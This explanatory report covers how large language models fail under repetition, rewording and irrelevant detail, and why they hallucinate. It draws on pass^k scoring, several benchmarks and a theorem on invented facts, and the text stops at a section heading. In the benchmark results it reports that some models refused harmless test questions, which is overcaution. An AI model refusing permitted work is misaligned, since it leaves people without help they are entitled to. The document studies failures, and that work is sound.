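# Known robustness and worst-case failures of large language models, and what they mean for model-generated training data

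## What language models are and how their failures are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, do mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's model, as Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026). But models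 of the same generation still miss some questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, includes one such question, about how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

Someone using a language model to search for a proof can discard any number of failed attempts, because the Lean proof checker can identify one that works. A chatbot user usually gets one answer and has no checker, so a measure of whether any of many attempts succeeds can badly mislead about how reliable that one answer is.

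### Training and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually followed. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.11 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Pretraining therefore favours the likely continuation, which is often but not always the true one. Because training lowers the average penalty over the whole body of text, a kind of text that makes up a ten-thousandth of it has only a small effect on the average, even if the model predicts it badly.

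Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations, ratings from people or other models, and answers to math and coding problems that a program can check. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can do a long calculation in stages.

A trained model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If a wrong first token has a probability of 3%, about three runs in a hundred will begin with it. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in another, so it has a success rate even on a single question.

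### Average-case and worst-case error

Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer to an input $x$, and $y$ for the correct answer. The loss $\ell$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right; where sampling makes the answer vary, $\ell$ can stand for the chance of a wrong one. Average-case error is an expectation over a distribution $D$ of inputs:

$$\text{average-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

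Worst-case error is a maximum over a set $A$ of allowed inputs:

$$\text{worst-case error} = \max_{(x,y)\in A}\ \ell(f(x),y)$$

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, 100 of which ask for the number of days between two dates. It gets all 100 date questions wrong and the other 9,900 right. Its average-case error is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so it is 99% accurate. Its worst-case error on the same questions is 1. A payroll clerk who asks only date questions will never get a correct answer, and could not have known this from the 99% figure.

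In general, if the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the inputs can be as high as $\varepsilon/\gamma$, up to a maximum of 1. With an average error of 1%, a model can fail on at most 10% of a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, but on all of a group that makes up a hundredth. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) describes the same problem in the theory of pretraining, where a small average error in predicting text could, in the worst case, fall entirely on the sentences that matter for a later task. The paper adds that real errors may be spread more evenly. Checking this requires measuring the error on each group.

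Research on adversarial inputs (inputs that someone finds by deliberate search because they make the model fail) mostly uses a mixture of the two quantities. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) sets it beside the plain average. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

where $B(x)$ contains the permitted variants of $x$. One takes the most damaging variant of each input and then averages over inputs. A model that gets nine out of ten rewordings of every question right has an average error of 10% and, by this formula, an error of 100%. For classifiers that take numerical inputs, $B(x)$ is typically a small ball around the original point. Sentences offer nothing so tidy, and a tester has to say in words what counts as a permitted change: a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, perhaps, or a typing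 error, or an added sentence that has no bearing on the answer.

In this report, robustness means how well a model's correct behaviour holds up when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, extend the term to factuality, safety and fairness, and note that studies are hard to compare because there is no standard definition. A robustness score means little unless the reader knows which input changes the testers allowed.

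*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) notes that classifiers trained against worst-case changes to their inputs lose accuracy on unchanged inputs. It proposes tolerating failure on a small proportion of the permitted changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places this compromise between an average-case approach that is accurate but brittle and a worst-case approach that is robust but conservative. For most everyday uses of a chatbot, people probably want something like this compromise, but it offers less protection against an attacker, who will search for the changes that still cause failures.

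Average-case error is easier to measure than worst-case error. A tester can estimate average-case error, with a known margin, from a random sample of inputs. For worst-case error over any large set, the tester can only search for failures. One failure proves that the worst case is bad, but a search can miss failures, so finding none proves very little.

### One success in several attempts, or success every time

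Because sampling makes answers vary, testers often put the same question to a model several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For one question on which the model succeeds with probability $p$, and with independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

Pass@k comes from programming, where unit tests (small automatic checks that a program does what it should) can pick the working solution out of a batch. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the standard way to estimate it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for testing models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, where an agent can't make several attempts at a customer's request and keep the best one.

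If a model succeeds on a question 97% of the time, the probability that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.03⁴, or more than 99.9999%. The probability that all four succeed is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. A model that looks nearly perfect by the first measure therefore still fails at least once in more than a tenth of all sets of four.

That calculation assumes the same success rate on every question. In practice, failures cluster, which changes the results considerably even when the average stays the same. The table uses 100 questions and an average success rate of 97% in every case.

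| Success rates on the 100 questions | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at 97% | 97% | above 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| 90 at 100%, ten at 70% | 97% | 99.9% | 92.4% |
| 97 at 100%, three at 0% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Clustering raises pass^4 and lowers pass@4. In the bottom row, the model fails the same three questions every time, so a second attempt never helps. This may be the easiest case to manage, because an operator can send those questions to a person, but only once someone has identified them. In the top row, any question may go wrong on any attempt, so there is no fixed set of questions to send.

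To compute pass^k for a whole test, one has to compute it for each task and then take the average, rather than raise the overall average to the power k, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The original τ-bench results show how large the difference can be. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 but long since superseded, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, all eight of eight attempts would have succeeded about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). The measured pass^8 was about 25%, so the model must have completed many tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

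If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, which is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Four successes in five attempts give a pass^2 of 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate instead gives 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. A record with no failures is also weak evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 97% will get through twenty attempts without a failure more than half the time.

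More attempts at the same tasks cannot make up for too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test with 20 tasks of widely differing difficulty and 20 attempts at each. The standard error of the average score was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 results as coming from 400 separate tasks, but 7.3 points when they correctly accounted for the tasks being a small sample of all possible tasks. Many differences on published leaderboards are smaller than 7.3 points.

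The same paper compares a model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training on simulated business tasks. On 104 banking-support tasks, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The rate went up on 69 tasks, down on 28 and stayed the same on seven. Some of these changes are noise, but 46 were statistically significant. Across all five business areas in the test, the trained model did clearly better on single attempts, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant at pass@5. Most likely, training made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do, which helps a customer who gets one attempt, but added few tasks that it could not do before.

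### Kinds of failure, and how an anecdote becomes a measurement

A failure rate does not explain why a model fails. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of several hundred studies, sorts failures into three types. Fundamental failures arise from how developers build and train models, and appear across many kinds of task. One example is a model that learns "A is B" from its training text but cannot supply "B is A". The survey attributes this to training in only one direction, and notes that BERT, an older model that processes the text on both sides of a word, does not have this problem. Application-specific limitations occur in a particular domain where people would expect competence, such as working out what another person believes or planning a robot's movements without asking for something physically impossible. Robustness failures are harder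 to spot because the model does well on the test as written, but its answer changes when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question or renames the variables in a piece of code.

The types overlap. The survey classifies a model's sensitivity to the order of information as both a fundamental failure and a robustness failure, which is reasonable because "fundamental" describes the cause and "robustness" the symptom. It also attributes part of the problem to post-training, since human raters have biases and a model trained on their ratings can end up with stronger versions of them. The word "fundamental" calls for some caution because much of the evidence comes from models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4 and o1. The survey is therefore a better guide to what causes failures than to how often they occur in current models.

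Song and colleagues observe that research on a failure commonly begins with a simple test that produces a glaring mistake. A screenshot of the mistake proves that the failure can happen, but not whether the model fails one time in two or one time in a thousand, or whether the person who posted it discarded fifty good answers first. Asking the model the same question many times addresses these two uncertainties.

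Testers next need to find out what caused the failure. A single question may involve counting, reading a picture and following an awkward instruction, so testers write new questions that isolate each skill, as Kelly and colleagues did with failures that people had shared on social media. The questions have to be new because a famous question and its answer soon appear in training text. Testers can use a template to change the names and numbers in an arithmetic word problem, compute each correct answer automatically, and produce several hundred variants within a day.

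Grading needs a fixed rule, and the questions need checking. In τ-bench, a program compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the only state that the rules and the customer's request permit, so the wording of the agent's replies matters little. Yao and colleagues also ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rechecked every task with a low success rate to make sure that ambiguous instructions weren't the cause.

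Even a careful test will usually overstate how often models fail in ordinary use if its designers chose questions because models had failed on them. The measured failure rate applies to those questions, and estimating the ordinary rate requires a sample of the questions people normally ask.

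## Changed answers after repetition, rewording or irrelevant detail

A model that answers a question correctly can get it wrong when its answer is sampled again or the question is changed slightly. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google measured the two effects together by testing 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on Humanity's First Exam (HFE), a set of 544 short questions that need no special knowledge. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When the same five had to answer four closely related questions correctly four times each, their average score fell to 85.8%.

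### Sixteen correct answers in a row

The 544 questions form 136 families of four. For each family, the writers began with a seed question that tests one skill, such as counting objects or reversing a string of letters, then wrote variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing a picture. In one family, every picture shows a few words in coloured letters. The seed asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, and the variants ask about the third letters on a neon sign, the vowels in a phrase and the second consonants on a whiteboard. Because the answers differ, a family tests whether a model can use one skill reliably, which is broader than testing whether it gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

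Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times. If $c_j$ of the six attempts at question $j$ succeed, the family's score is

$$\text{family pass}^{\wedge}4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This extends pass^4 from a single question to the whole family, and estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four at each question, all succeed. The measure is severe, because a model that gets 23 of its 24 attempts right scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%, for that family.

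The table shows the five best models and four others. The last two columns give family pass^4 for the two largest groups of questions.

| Model | One attempt | Family pass^4 | Math and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
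| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Refusals explain a little of this, because Anthropic's models sometimes declined harmless questions. Counting Opus 5.5's refusals as correct would raise its score to 67.4%.

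Kelly and colleagues compare these scores with family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds, which is 98.5% or higher for every model. They conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability and mostly fail because they use it inconsistently. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because a model can reach 100% on family pass@4 without ever solving the hardest question in any family. By their own breakdown, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest comes from questions that it sometimes got right.

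Failures also tend to cluster on particular questions, as they do for Gemini 4 Carbon. If each attempt had an independent 95.6% chance of success, all 16 attempts at a family's four questions would succeed 49% of the time. If failures clustered on particular questions but were unrelated within a family, the figure would be 77% (the average pass^4 for single questions, 93.8%, raised to the fourth power). The measured figure is 80.5%, so nearly all the clustering is at the level of the single question, and failure on one member of a family does little to predict failure on the other three.

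Different models also often fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined. The Google team had checked that all four followed the same logic and had clear answers. Something about that variant causes models from three companies to fail, so asking a second company's model to confirm an answer would often have missed the error.

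About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, assigned these labels, but a second model assigned almost the same share to perception (72%).

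To check that the questions were easy for people, four people answered each seed question without a calculator, search engine or other tools. The team kept a question family only if at least three of the four got its seed right. On the remaining seeds, people answered 90.8% correctly, typically in about a minute. That figure is somewhat inflated because the same answers decided which seeds stayed, yet it is still below the best models' single-attempt scores. If a person's errors were independent, someone with a 90.8% success rate would get 16 answers right in a row only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on repeated attempts or on the variants, so HFE cannot show that people are more consistent than the best models, but it does show that people and models make different mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.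 Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

None of these percentages is an everyday failure rate. A seed question entered the set only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four attempts. Each variant entered only if at least one of seven models failed it in the same way. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so HFE mostly measures how newer models do on questions that earlier models failed. Seeds and variants proved about equally hard, but the team had chosen both for being hard, so this result cannot show how much rewording would change a model's performance on an ordinary question.

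### Changing the surface of a problem

Testing that effect requires a different design. A tester keeps a problem's logic fixed, changes one thing that should not matter, such as the names, the numbers, the order of the answer options or the page layout, and compares the results before and after.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, is the best-known example. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in the blanks 50 times to make 50 versions of the test. Scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. The researchers also tried adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a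 bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut scores by up to 65%, and the researchers took the results as evidence that models imitate the steps of solutions in their training data instead of reasoning.

The smaller effects are weaker evidence than they look. If a model gets 90% of questions right, its score will vary by chance between versions of a 100-question test, with a standard deviation of up to three percentage points. Scores on two versions can easily differ by five points even if the model is no more sensitive to names and numbers than it should be. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. If a template replaces 12 × 5 with 47 × 38, a lower score may reflect trouble with multiplication rather than dependence on familiar wording.

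A better analysis compares each problem with its own altered version and looks only at those where the result changed. Suppose that of 100 problems, ten go from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The score drops by six points, but a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time if the alteration had no effect. The drops from irrelevant clauses were too large for chance to explain. People also tend to assume that every detail in an exam question is there for a reason, so judging how unusual the models' mistake is would require people's scores on the same altered problems.

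These results are from 2024 models. Three current models score 97.5% or more on family pass^4 across the 40 HFE families on arithmetic, rules and symbols. These families rename and reorder things, though they are not rewritten GSM8K problems. Such changes now cause few failures on short text problems for the best models at full reasoning effort.

Formatting had large effects in the same period. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reviews this work and cites differences of up to 76 percentage points from subtle changes in format (Sclar and colleagues, 2024). It also cites Mizrahi and colleagues (2024), who covered 20 models and 39 tasks and found that the wording of the instructions could change which model performed best. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on reasoning problems dropped by more than 30% when the premises were reordered so that they no longer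 followed the argument. Tam and colleagues (2024) found losses of 10% to 30% on tests that required a strict answer format. One possible cause is an answer field at the top of the form, which makes the model answer before it has written any reasoning.

The order of options in a multiple-choice test can distort a model's score. Suppose a model can work out 70% of the answers and picks option A whenever it can't. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, it scores 77.5%, which is 70% plus a quarter of the remaining 30%. It scores 100% if the correct answer is always A, and 70% if it never is. A tester who shows each question in all four rotations, and gives credit only when the model chooses the correct answer in every one, will get a score of 70%. Averaging over the rotations would still give 77.5%.

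### The car wash question

Some irrelevant details can make one kind of problem look like another. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) recounts how, in early 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that their car needed a wash and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The company Opper AI then put a version of the question to 53 models, and most of them also recommended walking.

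The question gives a distance and a choice between walking and driving, as people do when asking about convenience, but it doesn't state where the car is. People infer this without noticing, while the chatbots' answers were based only on distance. In Jo's own trials, about 70% of the wrong answers used the short distance as the reason to walk. Others included the point that walking saves fuel. One answer recommended walking even though it noted that the car could go through the wash bay "when you arrive".

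One question can't show how general the problem is, and this one soon became too famous to serve as a test. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 similar questions in 20 categories. One asks whether someone whose boat needs repair should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Another asks whether someone whose internet is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, and gave the right answer on every run for 74% of them. On the category that includes the boat question, the eight models averaged 40%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, got none right.

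These numbers are rough. Each category has only five questions, Tang reports no human scores, and newer models have since replaced all eight models tested. The paper also contradicts itself on the number of runs per question, giving ten in one place but reporting 300 responses per model in another, which would be three. With so few questions, BrainBench is useful mainly as a catalogue of cases, which shows that the car wash failure was not isolated.

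*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a much larger set of such cases. Each of its 1,145 requests rests on an impossible premise, surrounded by details that suggest a calculation, including six numbers on average. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam they took the day before yesterday. A third involves paying for groceries with an amusement park's game tokens. A correct response points out the problem and does not give a plan or a total as if the premise held.

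Of the 12 models in the test, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 avoided it on 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. All 12 date from mid-2026 or earlier.

Under the strict scoring, a response fails if it points out the impossible premise but does the calculation anyway, or if it mentions the problem only after a long calculation. The published percentages add up only if what Wu and colleagues call hard failures include the responses that mention the problem late. On that reading, Claude Opus 4.7 never mentioned the problem on about a fifth of the items, much less than the 45% on which it failed.

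SaliTrap also selected for failure. During construction, four of the 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, took turns answering candidate questions, and a question was included only after one of them had fallen for its trap. When a model spotted a trap too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. Wu and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use. Some questions are far removed from everyday use, such as one that asks for the cheapest navigation plan in a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss, about the strength inside a hospital MRI scanner, with an interference radius of two kilometres.

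Models also did much of the quality control that people did for HFE. When the Google team audited the families that had passed its human test, it discarded 115 of 251 because they had ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. SaliTrap had no human baseline and relied on language models to check that each trap was sound, so some of the failures it reports may come from flawed items, though the examples in the paper are mostly clear.

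Models avoided the trap less often when an item contained more numbers, and this held within each of the four types of trap. The result fits with the effect of irrelevant clauses in *GSM-Symbolic*, but it is weaker evidence because it compares different items. To separate the effect of the numbers from that of the situation, a tester would need to add numbers to the same request, one at a time.

### Stating a constraint and applying it

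A model that plans trips with a funnel full of sand might lack the relevant fact about funnels, or it might be able to state the fact when asked but fail to use it while planning. To try to tell these apart, Wu and colleagues collected the responses in which four models had noticed a trap but carried on with the request. In the plainest version of the test, they replaced the request with its premise and asked whether the premise was physically or realistically possible, and why. The models then gave a fully correct answer in 90% to 97% of cases.

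Another version kept the full request but added a note before it, warning that the premise might be impossible and telling the model to judge this first. The warning was enough for GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, in 98.8% of its cases, but for Claude Opus 4.6 in only 60.1%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose to 95.5% when the note said outright that the question was a trap.

GLM-5.1 avoided the trap on 27.1% of the benchmark's items. On another 44%, it noticed the problem early but still did as the user asked, and it judged 96.5% of these items correctly once the task was removed. GLM-5.1 could therefore state the constraint on about 70% of the benchmark, but it acted on it in fewer than half of those cases.

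Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had the relevant knowledge but the original task did not draw it out. This is convincing for the cases they retested, but not very surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their first response. The test left out the responses that never mentioned it, which is where missing knowledge would show up. It also had no control questions about things that are possible, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored well. Asking whether someone can carry sand in an open funnel is also easier than the original task, because the question singles out the one fact that matters.

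Jo's trials with the car wash question partly fill the first of these gaps. With no special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, or failed to clearly recommend driving, in all 20 trials. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. The follow-up question gives away the answer, but a model that didn't know the car has to be at the car wash could hardly have explained why the owner should drive. In this example at least, whether the model uses a fact it can state depends on whether that fact has already come up in the text.

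Asking a model about facts or rules may not show whether it will apply them unprompted. A model can pass a quiz that names a company's safety rules and then break one of them in a plan because the request didn't mention it. The test also needs to include tasks in which the rule applies but isn't mentioned.

### What prompts and longer reasoning repair

If a model has to bring up a fact before it can use it, an instruction to check for missing conditions should help. Wu and colleagues tried three short instructions on two models, putting one before every SaliTrap item. The most effective was to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements, and to stop if they did not. It raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. A more rigid instruction, to begin with a one-sentence verdict on feasibility, raised the scores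 less, to 43.8% and 32.1%.

These are large gains, but both models still failed on more than 40% of the items. The instruction might also make a model object to sensible requests, but the experiment can't measure how often because every SaliTrap item has an impossible premise. An operator would need to test the instruction on ordinary requests to find out.

Longer reasoning can have a similar effect, because it lets the model write down the condition before it answers. On HFE, it helped most with multi-step tasks. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon used an average of 29 reasoning tokens per question and scored 55.1% on family pass^4 for math and symbols. At high effort, with more than 6,000 tokens, it scored 97.5%. On vision, the same change raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all 18 models, extra effort raised the score for counting objects by an average of 1.9 points. The gains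 on vision tasks were probably small because the model converts a picture into numbers before it starts to write, and later text can't restore details lost in that conversion.

More reasoning effort does not always help. Gemini 4 Neon did as well at low effort as at its highest setting. On BrainBench, extended reasoning added about three points overall for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on simple physics questions by 26.7 points. Tang suggests that extended reasoning led the models to abandon correct first answers. That is possible, but the drop amounts to four of 15 responses, from three runs of five questions.

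The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answer more than the facts in the prompt, as Jo found with the car wash question. The first study tested different combinations of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. The instructions included STAR, a scheme from job-interview coaching in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result in that order. The follow-up used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

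| Instructions | Model | Recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role, plus facts about the user and the car | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Role, plus STAR | Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and the facts | Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Role, plus STAR | Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 |
| STAR inside a prompt of over 60 lines, first user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
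| STAR inside the same prompt, second user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

The facts included that the car was parked in the driveway, which was enough to answer correctly, but the model used this in only six trials. STAR worked far better without adding any information. The difference came from how the model filled in the task. In all 17 successes, it wrote that the car had to get to the car wash, and the rest of the answer followed from that requirement. In all three failures, it wrote that the person had to get there.

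The longer prompt came from InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews. It contained the same four STAR steps, but also told the model to play a job candidate, lead with specifics and use 30 to 60 words for most answers. Jo's explanation is that these instructions make the model give its conclusion first. In one separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then went through the four steps, found that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. The model generates each token from the ones before it, so reasoning that comes after the opening recommendation can't change it.

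This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The two prompts differ in length, role and word limit as well as in the instruction to lead with specifics, and Jo did not remove that instruction to see whether the answers recovered. The order of reasoning and conclusion also does not obviously explain why the two user profiles gave different results within the same long prompt. All the trials used one question and switched off the model's extended reasoning, which would normally come before any visible answer. A developer can still act on the result without knowing the cause. InterviewMate's prompt had grown over several months through additions that each seemed sensible, and only retesting the whole prompt could show whether the STAR instruction still worked.

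## Invented facts and the failure to say "I don't know"

The models that recommended walking to the car wash could state the missing fact when asked about it. In other cases a model doesn't know the fact and makes one up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

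Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. A model can instead abstain by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Kalai and three co-authors, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offer a theorem to explain why pretraining produces hallucinations. They also offer an argument about incentives to explain why post-training fails to remove them, but the evidence for this argument is less complete.

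### Judging statements and making them

The theorem links writing valid text to telling valid text from errors. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false birthdays.

Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid (in $V$) or an error (in $E$). We assume that training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, although real training text contains some. A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$.

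The next step turns the model into a classifier for a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from $p$, and half are errors picked evenly from $E$. The classifier labels an item valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise. Since $1/|E|$ is the chance of picking any particular error at random, a text above this threshold looks more like the model's own output than like a random error. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items that the classifier gets wrong, then

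$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of 2 is there because valid texts make up only half of the test. The term $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of ways to be right to ways to be wrong. It is tiny for birthdays and large for true-or-false questions, where the bound becomes useless. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training text. It is a weak measure of calibration because it uses only a single threshold.

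The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. An error to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold adds $1/(2|E|)$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ and more than twice that, over $1/|E|$, to err. The other kind of mistake is a valid text with a probability at or below the threshold. If $\delta$ is small, the model has to give the texts at or below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones get at most $1/|E|$ each, and so at most $|V|/|E|$ together, and the rest of that probability goes to errors.

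Birthdays that never appeared in training illustrate the bound. In the version of the theorem that includes questions, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training text always gives a date, and the model, having no information, gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, true or false. It is therefore wrong on the true dates, which make up half the test, and $\delta$ is zero because nothing is above the threshold. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

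### Facts that appear once

How often a base model invents birthdays depends on how often people it has never read about come up. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates that frequency from the training text. If you remove one birthday statement at random, the chance that no other copy remains equals the share of statements that appear only once. If no copy remains, the removed statement would have been new to anyone who had read only the rest. So if 20% of the birthday statements appear once, about 20% of further statements will concern people whose birthday hasn't appeared.

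Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with the earlier bound. For facts with no pattern to learn, and with sr as the share of the $N$ training examples that appear once, at least 99% of the time

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With 20% of birthdays appearing once, 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With only a million examples it is a much weaker 7.7%, because the correction for chance is larger. The usual summary, that a base model should err on at least about 20% of birthdays, therefore assumes a very large training set. A matching result describes an efficient method whose error rate is also close to 20%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

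The facts that appear once in the training data indicate how many people are missing from it. The theorem does not require a model to get those facts wrong. A model with a perfect memory would reproduce every one of those dates and would still have to guess about the missing people.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained these on 10,000 film facts at a time (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented films rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. That slope is half of what would be expected from a perfectly calibrated model, and calibration did get worse as one-off facts became more common. They also fine-tuned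 larger language models on biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%, apparently because it made the models more likely to produce facts they had learned well. This goes against the common practice of removing duplicates from training text.

### What the theorem assumes

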